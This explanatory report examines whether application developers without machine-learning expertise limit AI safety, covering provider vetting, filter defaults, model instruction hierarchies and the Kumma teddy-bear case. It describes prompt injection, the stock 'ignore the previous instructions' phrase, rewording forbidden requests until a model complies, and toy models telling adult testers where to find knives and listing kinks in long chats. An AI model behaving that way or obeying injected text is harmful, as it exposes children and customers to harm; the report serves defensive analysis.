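# Application developers without machine-learning expertise as a bottleneck for AI safety

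## How a frontier model reaches an application

Companies that train large AI models and offer them to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called *providers*. The most capable general-purpose models of the day are called *frontier models*. People use a frontier model either in a product the provider runs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or in one that somebody else has built, such as a bank's help chat, a tutoring app or a tool that summarises contracts. A company or person that builds such a product on a provider's model is called an *integrator*.

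A web developer can add a frontier model to a site with a few lines of code, much as they would add a map or a payment service, without knowing how the model works. Providers study how models fail and train them to refuse harmful requests, but the application developer decides what data the model can access and what actions it can take in the finished product. The bottleneck claim is that if many application developers have never learned what can go wrong, their inexperience may limit the safety of AI in everyday use more than the models do.

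### The routes from provider to user

The path from a frontier model to an application involves more companies than the model developer and the application developer. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They describe a chain of chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model providers, toolmakers and application builders, ending with businesses and consumers. One company often fills several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot.

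An integrator's most direct route to a model is the provider's API (application programming interface), through which a program sends text to the model and receives a reply. Cloud companies also resell access to the same models. The developer documentation around OpenAI's *Changelog* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as cloud providers for its models, and Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. IBM, one of the companies in Cen and colleagues' data, rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so those clients may never read OpenAI's documentation. Some models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the provider's involvement.

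The route affects who can watch the traffic for misuse. On the direct API, every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can screen it. Some business customers, however, have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, in June 2026 the company began requiring every prompt and output from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, whatever the route. Anthropic held the data for customers on the direct API, while customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud kept it in their own cloud environment. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until the model answers one version.

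Within three months Anthropic had announced a different arrangement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the models. The scheme entered public beta in November. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud. OpenAI announced a service with a similar aim in September. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the launch event, describes it as safety review without stored content. With an open-weight model, only the party running the machines, such as the integrator or a hosting company, can see the traffic, so the provider learns of a failure only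 if somebody reports it.

A layer of other people's software usually sits between the model and the finished product. One example is a framework, a library of ready-made code that passes messages to the model, keeps track of the conversation and connects the model to databases. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced the components of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and programs. The applications listed 6,089 library versions directly and pulled in another 2,773 through them. Some applications, including a news summariser, depended on more than 20 libraries, many with known critical security flaws. Only 2,008 of the applications stated which model they used. Hugging Face hosts many demonstrations and hobby projects, so the sample is a rough guide at best to commercial products,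 but it gives an idea of how much of an application's code its developer may never have read.

### A shop's support chatbot

Suppose an online shop wants a support chatbot that can answer questions, look up orders and issue refunds. The shop's only web developer builds it on a provider's API.

A customer messages a shop to say that order 4471 arrived broken. The shop's application sends the model the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the customer normally does not see), the conversation so far, and descriptions of two tools, one for looking up orders and one for refunds. The model requests a lookup of order 4471. It cannot reach the database itself, so the shop's code reads the request, queries the database and sends back the result. The model then requests a refund of $60, the shop's code pays it, and the model writes a reply to the customer. A model that acts through tools over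 several steps like this is an *agent*.

The developer can add a check at each point where the model hands over to code, but nothing in the process requires one. Code that pays any refund the model requests will work in a demonstration, and so will code that looks up any order number without checking that the order belongs to the user. The developer makes at least seven decisions before launch, some of them without realizing it.

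| Matter | What the developer can choose | What happens if nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Which topics to cover, what the refund policy is, what never to promise | The model acts as a general assistant and may invent a policy |
| Data | Only the order's contents, price and delivery date | The lookup returns the whole customer record, address and phone number included |
| Tools | Refunds only on the customer's own orders, up to a fixed sum | The refund tool accepts any order and any amount |
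| Filters (separate checks on text going in or coming out) | Block card numbers, abuse and off-topic requests | The shop relies on the model's training and on whatever the provider screens |
| Tests | Hostile and confused conversations, repeated after every change | The developer types in a few friendly questions |
| Logging | Conversations and tool requests, with an alert for unusual refunds | The shop finds out from its bank statement |
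| Human involvement | Staff approve large refunds and take over disputes | The model has the last word |

Several of these choices require no knowledge of machine learning. A careful programmer would cap refunds no matter who requested them. Other choices require knowing how models in particular behave. A developer may write "never refund more than $50" in the system prompt and believe this sets a limit, when it is only an instruction that the model will usually follow. The developer may also be unaware of prompt injection, a weakness in which a model treats text in a customer's message or an order note as if it were an instruction from the shop.

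The provider is badly placed to make these choices for the shop. Even with a full view of the traffic, it sees only text, and it cannot tell from that whether order 4471 belongs to the person asking about it.

### Who the integrators are

An integrator without machine-learning expertise can write software or direct a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and changes software on request), but has no training in how models fail. Even skilled people may lack this knowledge, such as an experienced bank programmer, or a statistician who has trained many models but never exposed one to hostile users.

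The literature often calls integrators "downstream developers", but the term's scope varies. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use it only for those who modify another organisation's model, whether by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), scaffolding (software around the model that extends what it can do) or other techniques. This excludes anyone who uses a model as it comes. The builder of the shop's chatbot is an integrator whether or not this definition applies. A chatbot that only answers questions uses the model as it comes, so its builder falls outside the definition, while one with a refund tool arguably has scaffolding, which would bring its builder within it.

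The closest figure to a count of integrators comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in October 2025 that four million developers were building with the company's tools, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. He also said the API was processing more than six billion tokens, or word fragments, a minute. The developer figure is over a year old and probably now too low, since ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion in the same period. It also doesn't separate machine-learning engineers from web developers, or products with a million customers from weekend experiments. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI invites developers to launch applications inside ChatGPT, which is making the provider's own product harder to distinguish from everyone else's.

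Far fewer companies provide the models. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and put Anthropic at 32% of companies' production use of language models in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20% and Meta at 9%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). Another venture firm's survey, reported in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI well ahead, with about 56% of companies' spending on models, and found Anthropic in production use at 44% of firms. The respondents were 100 chief information officers from Forbes' list of 2,000 large companies. They expected OpenAI to hold 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts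 to multi-model reality*.

The two surveys differ on the leader at least partly because Menlo measured use and a16z measured money. In both, three providers have most of the market, with 77% of use in Menlo's figures and 89% of the expected 2026 market in a16z's. Neither survey is much of a guide to small businesses such as the shop.

Cen and colleagues reach a similar result by another method. Among 1,204 companies with recorded ties concerning AI models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of the relationships. The researchers expect that weighting the relationships by revenue would show more concentration. Their search started from 36 large providers, so it covers that end of the industry best. They conclude that concentration across the whole network is rising. The share held by the top tenth has trended upward, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would produce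 the same concentration score, which suggests that concentration is falling.

Because the market is highly concentrated, a change that three or four providers make to their products can reach millions of integrators at once, whereas teaching integrators means reaching them one at a time.

### The bottleneck claim

The testable claim is that better models and better safety research would reduce harm less than expected, because integrators do not apply what is already known. Establishing this requires showing that applications are insecure and that, in each case, a remedy existed but the integrator left it out for lack of knowledge. If the claim is right, integrators who understand how models fail should build noticeably safer applications than untrained integrators using the same model, and giving untrained integrators a better model should improve safety less than expected.

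Part of the case rests on *AI safety is not a model property*, an article that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in March 2024 in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most questions about safety can't be answered until someone specifies where and how the model will operate, and that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model.

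McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering judges a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. By contrast, safety work on frontier models typically covers dangers that do not depend on the application, such as a model giving instructions for making bombs.

The essay supports the bottleneck claim less than its title suggests. It is mainly about deliberate misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection, which the shop is more likely to face. They make exceptions for content that is harmful in any setting, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also accept that a provider that keeps its model closed can monitor queries and identify malicious users afterwards, which they consider far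 easier than building safety into the model. Most importantly, they do not propose better-informed integrators as the solution. They would rely on email scanners and lists of blocked addresses to counter phishing, and these protect the recipient no matter who built the application. The essay therefore gives good reason to think that no provider can secure the shop's chatbot through the model alone, but it does not establish whether the missing part is the developer's knowledge.

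A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes "skill and careful consideration". On that view, developers' lack of machine-learning expertise matters a good deal, because it leaves them poorly equipped to decide.

Two explanations other than lack of expertise would account for many of the same failures. First, developers may have weak incentives. A developer may know that refunds need a cap but skip it to meet a launch date or because somebody else will bear the loss. In that case, training would change little. Second, there may be faults that no integrator can fix. Williams and colleagues observe that developers who modify a model may be unable to find the risks they have created if they lack access to the underlying model or information about it.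 Where that is the obstacle, an expert's application will fail much as a beginner's does, and the provider will have to address the problem.

A single application can have all of these problems at once. The shop's developer might never have heard of prompt injection, might have put off the refund cap to meet a deadline, and might be using a model that no filter fully protects. The most useful evidence would therefore come from comparing trained and untrained developers who build the same product on the same model under the same pressure.

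## What providers check before and after giving access

An integrator first deals with a provider on the sign-up page, where the provider could ask what the integrator is building and how well they understand the risks. The best evidence on what providers ask comes from a March 2026 report by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that surveys dangerous toys every year. Its researchers applied for access as a toymaker.

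### Signing up

PIRG applied to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that it used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", so anyone who read the form would have known to expect an AI toy. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that four of the five companies asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

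PIRG then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that played a child's teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. The platforms were OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story. Anthropic's question did not prevent the build, but it could still have been useful because it gives the company a record of who intends to make products for children. R.J. Cross, who led the research, told Landymore that this was the least she would want if she ran an AI company.

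The only identity check PIRG described at sign-up was a payment card, which shows who is paying but nothing about the product. None of the questions PIRG reported dealt with the builder's competence, such as how the company would test the bear. However, a 15-minute prototype is far from a toy on sale, and a provider might look more closely at an account once its traffic grew.

### What the terms require

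Developers must also accept the provider's terms to get access, and these terms vary more between providers than the sign-up forms do. The table lists the rules on minors as PIRG and NBC News described them in March 2026.

| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for developers whose products reach minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed, but the developer must keep minors safe and away from sexual, violent or graphic self-harm content |
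| Google | 13 | Forbidden in any service that targets under-18s or that they are likely to use |
| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed with age-appropriate safeguards and a notice that the product uses AI; organisations must accept extra guidelines |
| xAI | 13 | The business terms leave out the age limit in the consumer terms |

Google has the strictest rule of the four providers but asked PIRG no questions that would help enforce it. PIRG found five toys online whose makers claimed to use Google's models and more than 20 whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's. These counts are unreliable because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products and others claimed to use both companies' systems.

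NBC News found that Anthropic does not show its extra guidelines to developers who register as "individuals" instead of organisations. Somebody building a toy alone at home can therefore sign up without seeing them, but probably needs them more than a company with a legal department does.

OpenAI's rules on AI toys are hard to reconcile. The company confirmed to Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. But the usage policies it referred them to allow toymakers to build on those models as long as they protect minors. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use OpenAI's tools for detecting harmful content.

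### The Kumma bear

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose other models on a web page. In November 2025 Murray and colleagues published tests of Kumma and two other talking toys, Curio's Grok rocket and the Miko 3 robot.

On GPT-4o, the bear told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes also advising them to ask an adult. The worst results came in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. One began with the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for dates. When the tester then mentioned "kink", the bear listed varieties of it and asked which would be most fun to try. In others, it described teacher-student role play that no tester had brought up. The step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from another company's model, Mistral Large, so OpenAI's rules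 could not have prevented them.

The testers were adults and were sometimes persistent, and Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. But the weakness the testers exposed was already public, because OpenAI had acknowledged three months earlier that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

The other two toys performed better. Miko 3 carried almost nothing over from one prompt to the next, so its conversations had little chance to drift. The Grok rocket stayed within its limits even in long sessions. Its maker, Curio, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but Murray and colleagues could not confirm that the rocket was using an OpenAI model. If it was, the toymaker's own work probably explains much of the difference. That would support the view that integrators' choices matter, but it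 wouldn't show that FoloToy's problem was ignorance. Unlike some competitors, FoloToy did not advertise strong safeguards, which could equally mean that it had not made them a priority.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies, and FoloToy said it was halting sales of all its products for a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. The halt was brief or incomplete, since the news agency AFP found Kumma still on sale on the company's website that month, at the same price but now using a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform.

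FoloToy resumed sales in late November, after what it called a full week of review. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore noticed that customers could select GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, and concluded that the suspension appeared to be over. Neither company confirmed this. In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

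The headline about restored access was therefore probably wrong, at least about OpenAI's decision. It is not known whether FoloToy got around the ban. Landymore suggests that the company may have lied about the model, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It could also have bought access through a reseller.

The Kumma bear improved, whatever model it was running. PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, and Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy credited new filters and safety rules, while Landymore thought the change of model was mostly responsible. No published test separates the two effects, so the case doesn't show how much a better model makes up for a weak integrator.

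Bad publicity did not have the same effect on Alilo, whose toy bunny gave sexually explicit answers in PIRG's tests in 2025. Alilo promised a rigorous review, but the bunny failed again in 2026, as did GoLabs' toy panda, and the safeguards on both weakened as conversations went on. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates children's media, found 27% of the outputs it collected from AI toys unsuitable for children, although every toy it tested had safeguards on sensitive topics. The toymakers evidently knew they needed safeguards, but either could not make them work or did not spend enough on trying.

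### What monitoring can see

In response to PIRG's sign-up test, OpenAI said that its rules apply to every developer and that it acts against those who break them. It also said it runs classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as sexual or violent, to help keep its services from harming minors. Anthropic told NBC News that developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and follow its usage policy. Google and xAI did not reply.

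OpenAI enforced its rules against FoloToy, but only after PIRG raised concerns. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI's classifiers had flagged FoloToy's bear before then.

One reason may be that the offending text, like that of a phishing email, was harmful only because of its context. The same explanation of bondage is acceptable for an adult but not for a five-year-old. When a toy uses the API, the provider doesn't have the birth date of the toy's user. PIRG's testers were adults, and any classifier that guessed ages would have identified them as adults.

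A provider may find clues in the requests it receives that a product is meant for children. A system prompt may describe a bear that talks to toddlers, and a conversation that moves from Peppa Pig to kink should raise suspicion. The provider can notice that shift even in a long conversation, because each request normally includes the conversation so far. But a toymaker can tell the model to be a friendly bear without mentioning children, and a provider that stores nothing for a customer has less to review after a complaint.

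Matching a product to an account is also hard. In December 2025, after PIRG's tests of the Alilo bunny, OpenAI was still investigating whether Alilo used its API, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Outsiders have even less information. The BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds in November 2026 and received a self-harm crisis message in reply to a question about sex. Nobody could find out who made the toy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained, in a letter organised by PIRG and the advocacy group Fairplay, that toymakers do not make clear which models they use or how they tested them, according to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*.

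A provider could fix part of this with little effort by asking each account holder to register the name of every product and the age of its intended users. If a parent or tester then reported a bad toy, the provider could look it up by name.

### The case against stricter vetting

Reviewing every applicant would be expensive. Spending ten minutes on each of OpenAI's four million developers would take about 670,000 hours of staff time, or a year's work for more than 300 people, and most of those developers have no plans to make anything for children. The delay would hurt small firms most, such as the shop whose developer wants a support chatbot by Friday and benefits from the quick sign-up that PIRG criticises.

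This is a good argument against reviewing every applicant, but a much weaker one against asking every applicant one question and reviewing only those who say they are building for children. Some applicants would lie, but a false answer would give the provider clear grounds for closing the account. Careless or inexperienced developers, who are the concern here, also have less reason to lie than deliberate abusers do.

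Closer monitoring reduces users' privacy, and the users of AI toys are children. *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the toymaker Bondu left about 50,000 records of conversations with its AI toys openly accessible. If providers kept more conversations to catch bad toys, they would create more records that could leak.

The hardest objection to answer is that toymakers can go elsewhere. An open-weight model requires no account, so the company that trained it has nothing to suspend. FoloToy already offered its customers a choice of hosted models and had a replacement for OpenAI's within days. Strict vetting by the leading providers might push toymakers towards models that are worse at handling conversations with children. But many toymakers advertise OpenAI's name, evidently because they think it helps sell toys, and a small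 company may lack the equipment and skill to run a model itself. Vetting would probably stop some careless builders but make little difference to determined ones.

### Retailers and states

Most of the new checks in late 2026 came from outside the AI companies. In November NBC News tested a plush cat from Contixo, which advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. The testers were again adults who asked about historical atrocities, and the cat described massacres and gang rape. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores. Contixo says on its website that the cat runs on ChatGPT, but Antipov reports that the exact model could not be established.

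By December 3 Amazon had removed AI toys from at least eight brands, according to Fairplay, and was requiring sellers to get approval before listing such toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that eBay had not yet done the same and that Fairplay could still find a few AI toys on Amazon.

Retailers struggle to keep removed products off sale, much as OpenAI may have struggled to keep FoloToy cut off. Amazon delisted a toy bunny that connected to ChatGPT, but another seller listed it within 48 hours, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Amazon then removed that listing too. But a retailer can read the packaging, which gives it information that a provider lacks. Many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three while giving the age range as 16 to 18, a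 contradiction that anyone could see on the page.

Two states have gone further and suspended sales. California's four-year moratorium on certain chatbot toys for under-16s begins on January 1, 2027, and New York's five-year moratorium on toys for children 12 and under begins on February 22. Both cover only toys. A tutoring app or a shop's support chatbot can go online without any retailer looking at it, so the provider is the only outside party that can ask questions before launch.

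## Documentation, default settings and safety tools

Once a provider accepts the payment card, the developer receives an API key, a password that the application sends with each request, and can start building. The model's training gives the product some protection, and the provider may also run checks that the developer cannot switch off. Any further filtering may be up to the developer. The same model can come with filters on or off by default, depending on which company sells access to it.

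### If the developer changes nothing

The table shows the default settings on five routes in late 2026. The rule about switching off Azure's filters comes from an older Microsoft guide.

| Route to the model | Filters at the start | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | No moderation scores unless the request asks for them | Request free scores and write code that acts on them |
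| Google's Gemini API | Adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Turn on any of five filters, each at one of three strengths |
| Microsoft Azure | On for prompts and replies, at medium severity | Make filters stricter or looser; switching them off needs approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | None until the developer creates a "guardrail" | Choose from six kinds of filter and name the guardrail in the request |
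| Open-weight model on the developer's own machines | None outside the model | Add a separate filter |

Microsoft has the strictest default settings. It applies safety policies to every model in its Azure OpenAI service except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The policies cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, copyrighted material and prompt injection by users, and Microsoft checks both the model's inputs and its outputs. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, any customer can adjust the strength of the filters, but only certain large accounts can apply for permission to turn them off. However, every customer can turn off the detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety measures). For a shop whose chatbot pays refunds, that detector probably matters more than the filter for violent language.

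OpenAI sells its models directly without Microsoft's filters. If the shop moved its chatbot from Azure to OpenAI's own API, the chatbot would keep answering customers as before, and the developer might not notice that the filters were gone.

Since the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI has rated requests for risk, and it currently acts mainly on suspicious biology and chemistry. If an application's requests repeatedly exceed a risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. A developer can make this less likely by sending a *safety identifier*, a code that stands for one user, with each request, so that OpenAI can block that user without affecting the application's other users. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. Adding one takes a single line of code, so a developer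 who leaves it out has quite possibly never heard of it.

The Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. According to Google's *Safety settings*, all of them are off by default on current models. Google also has protections that developers cannot change. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers using its Firebase app platform, gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what these cover.

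Amazon Bedrock offers the same filters for many of the models it resells, whichever company made them. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that a developer bundles filters into a guardrail and gives its number when calling the model. The presets are sensible once the developer has created a guardrail. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, from the cloud-management software company Turbot, lists medium strength for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, and high strength against prompt attacks. AWS also lets a company enforce guardrails across its accounts, so one knowledgeable person can protect the work of many colleagues, but the shop has only a single web developer and no such person.

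A developer who downloads an open-weight model gets only whatever safety training its maker gave it. Separate filter models are available, but some need instructions. UC San Diego's *Safety and security*, written for developers at the university, uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts requests according to a policy the developer writes. The example policy forbids requests for credentials and secret keys. To write a policy for the shop, the developer would need to know what could go wrong there, and an inexperienced developer lacks that knowledge.

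### How Google's default changed

An earlier version of Google's documentation shows that its filters by default blocked content in every category if it had a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google later changed the default to "Block none" for its newer stable models and kept the stricter setting for most others. The current default is "Off". Google's reason is that the models are now safe enough on their own and that their ordinary behaviour suits most applications.

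That may well be true of most conversations, although Google's Firebase guide warns that models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. The change has also made some advice out of date. The Neural Base's *Safety block*, a five-minute lesson for beginners, states that Gemini blocks harmful content by default. Its introduction says that anyone building a consumer chatbot with no special requirements can skip the lesson, because the default of blocking medium-probability content and above is appropriate.

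A developer who followed this advice on a current model would have no adjustable filter running but would believe that one was. This developer looked for guidance, and the guidance was probably right when it was written. A general course on how models fail might not have helped, but a line in each API response stating which filters were active would have.

### What the filters can catch

OpenAI offers its moderation model for free. It scores text and images for harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and developers can request the scores along with the main model's reply. The scores don't stop the main model from replying, so the developer's code has to decide whether to show the reply to the user. OpenAI advises against blocking automatically based on a score, because even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

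The service has several traps for a developer in a hurry:

- Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it, but the scores arrive only when the reply is complete. By then the customer may have read it.
- If a moderation step fails, the API returns an error in place of the scores. Code that looks only for a flag could mistake this for a pass.
- OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the moderation model, so a cut-off that the developer tuned in spring may be wrong by autumn.
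- The model does not classify audio, so the maker of a talking toy has to send it a transcript.

Even a toymaker who handled all of this could not rely on the scores alone. OpenAI's sexual category covers content meant to arouse and excludes sex education, so a matter-of-fact list of kinks like the Kumma bear's might or might not count. Telling a small child where to find knives doesn't fit any of the categories well.

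On the Gemini API, Google's filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe it would be. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. On Google Cloud, which offers the same family of models, the default method also counts severity, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. A developer who moves between the two could therefore choose the same filter strength and get different results.

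Most of this is irrelevant to the shop, because a message confirming a $600 refund contains nothing offensive, even if the customer was owed $60. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also uses an online shop's assistant as its example, but the danger it describes is inappropriate language and images.

Amazon's other filters would be more useful to the shop. One detects personal information and can mask it, which might hide a phone number that the order lookup returned by mistake. Another compares a reply with a source document and can block claims that the document does not support, such as an invented returns policy. A third tests replies against a set of logical rules. These detectors will miss some cases, and at least the one for personal information works by estimating probabilities. None of the six kinds of filter can check who placed an order, so the developer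 still has to do that in ordinary code.

### Whose instructions the model follows

Developers influence the model most directly through the system prompt. How far the model obeys it depends on an order of authority that the provider sets and trains the model to follow. OpenAI publishes its order of authority in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) assigns every instruction to one of five levels of authority. *Root* rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. They mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority. *System* rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them, for instance by the user's age. The *developer's* instructions rank below these and above the *user's*. *Guidelines* rank lowest, and even a hint can override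 them. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

A model drops some defaults only when explicitly instructed to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness and objectivity among these. A shop's developer can therefore instruct the model to promote the shop's own brand of kettle instead of comparing brands fairly. OpenAI has committed not to override such principles in ChatGPT. It encourages API developers to do the same but doesn't require it, and it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. This is a weak safeguard for the shop's customers, because they came to buy a kettle and didn't choose the chatbot.

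Under this ranking, a system prompt instruction that forbids refunds above $50 takes priority over a customer's demand for $60, but the model may still not follow it. OpenAI aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior and acknowledges that the models do not yet fully follow it. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally instill the wrong behavior, and it can't cover every situation users will create.

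The ranking also depends on where the developer puts each piece of text. OpenAI gives no authority to tool results or to text the developer has marked as quoted or untrusted. If the shop's code returns an order note as a tool result, the model should treat the note as information and ignore any commands in it. If the developer pastes the same note into the customer's message as plain text, the note gains the customer's authority, though both versions would work equally well in a demonstration.

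OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on October 29, 2026, which reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the familiar division of roles, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

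*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the two editions line by line and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, but one rule has moved. Controlling side effects, which includes avoiding actions that are hard to reverse, used to be a root rule and is now at user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he relays an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. If it does make a difference, a developer at a business like the shop who writes "process refunds without asking questions", hoping for a faster chatbot, could remove some of the model's caution without meaning to.

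Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is the constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic distinguishes three parties whose instructions count: itself, *operators* (its word for integrators) and users. Within the usage policies, operators can adjust Claude's default behaviour, restrict what it does or give users more freedom, but they cannot remove the hard constraints. Anthropic may also issue supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests, and wants Claude to put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness.

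Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. For a developer, looking up a rule with a stated level of authority should be easier than predicting a model's judgement. But he complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers and teach little about the difficult cases a developer would want to look up.

### Guides, test results and notice of changes

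OpenAI's *Safety best practices* takes a few minutes to read, and most of it requires no knowledge of machine learning. OpenAI advises developers to attack their own application before other people do, have a person review outputs wherever possible, require users to log in, and give them a way to report problems that someone monitors. It also suggests avoiding generated text where a simpler method would work. For example, the shop's chatbot could answer many questions by sending the customer to the best-matching help article.

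Some of the advice is less reliable. OpenAI recommends limiting the length of users' messages to help prevent prompt injection. A limit may stop elaborate attacks, but OpenAI's own example of an injection, a request to ignore the previous instructions and do something else, would fit within any practical limit.

The guide is also mainly about text and doesn't cover how to limit what a model's tools can do. OpenAI covers this on a page about safeguards for cybersecurity work, where it recommends denying unauthorised actions, pausing high-risk ones until a person approves them, and keeping audit logs. The refund tool needs these safeguards, but a web developer building a support chatbot has little reason to open a page about cybersecurity.

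AWS provides a window where developers can test a guardrail before using it. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard and directs users to Promptfoo, another testing tool. With any of these tools, the developer still has to think of the hostile customers to test against.

Providers publish their own test results, most fully in *system cards*, the reports that accompany major models. In March 2026 OpenAI also released a set of scenarios for measuring how closely its models follow the Model Spec. The shop's developer could use some of these results. If a system card showed that hostile text manipulated the model even once in a hundred attempts, the developer would have a good reason to put the refund cap in code. The developer would have no use for a finding about the model's knowledge of virology. No provider can report how often the model will break this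 shop's refund policy, because its tests did not include the shop's system prompt and tools.

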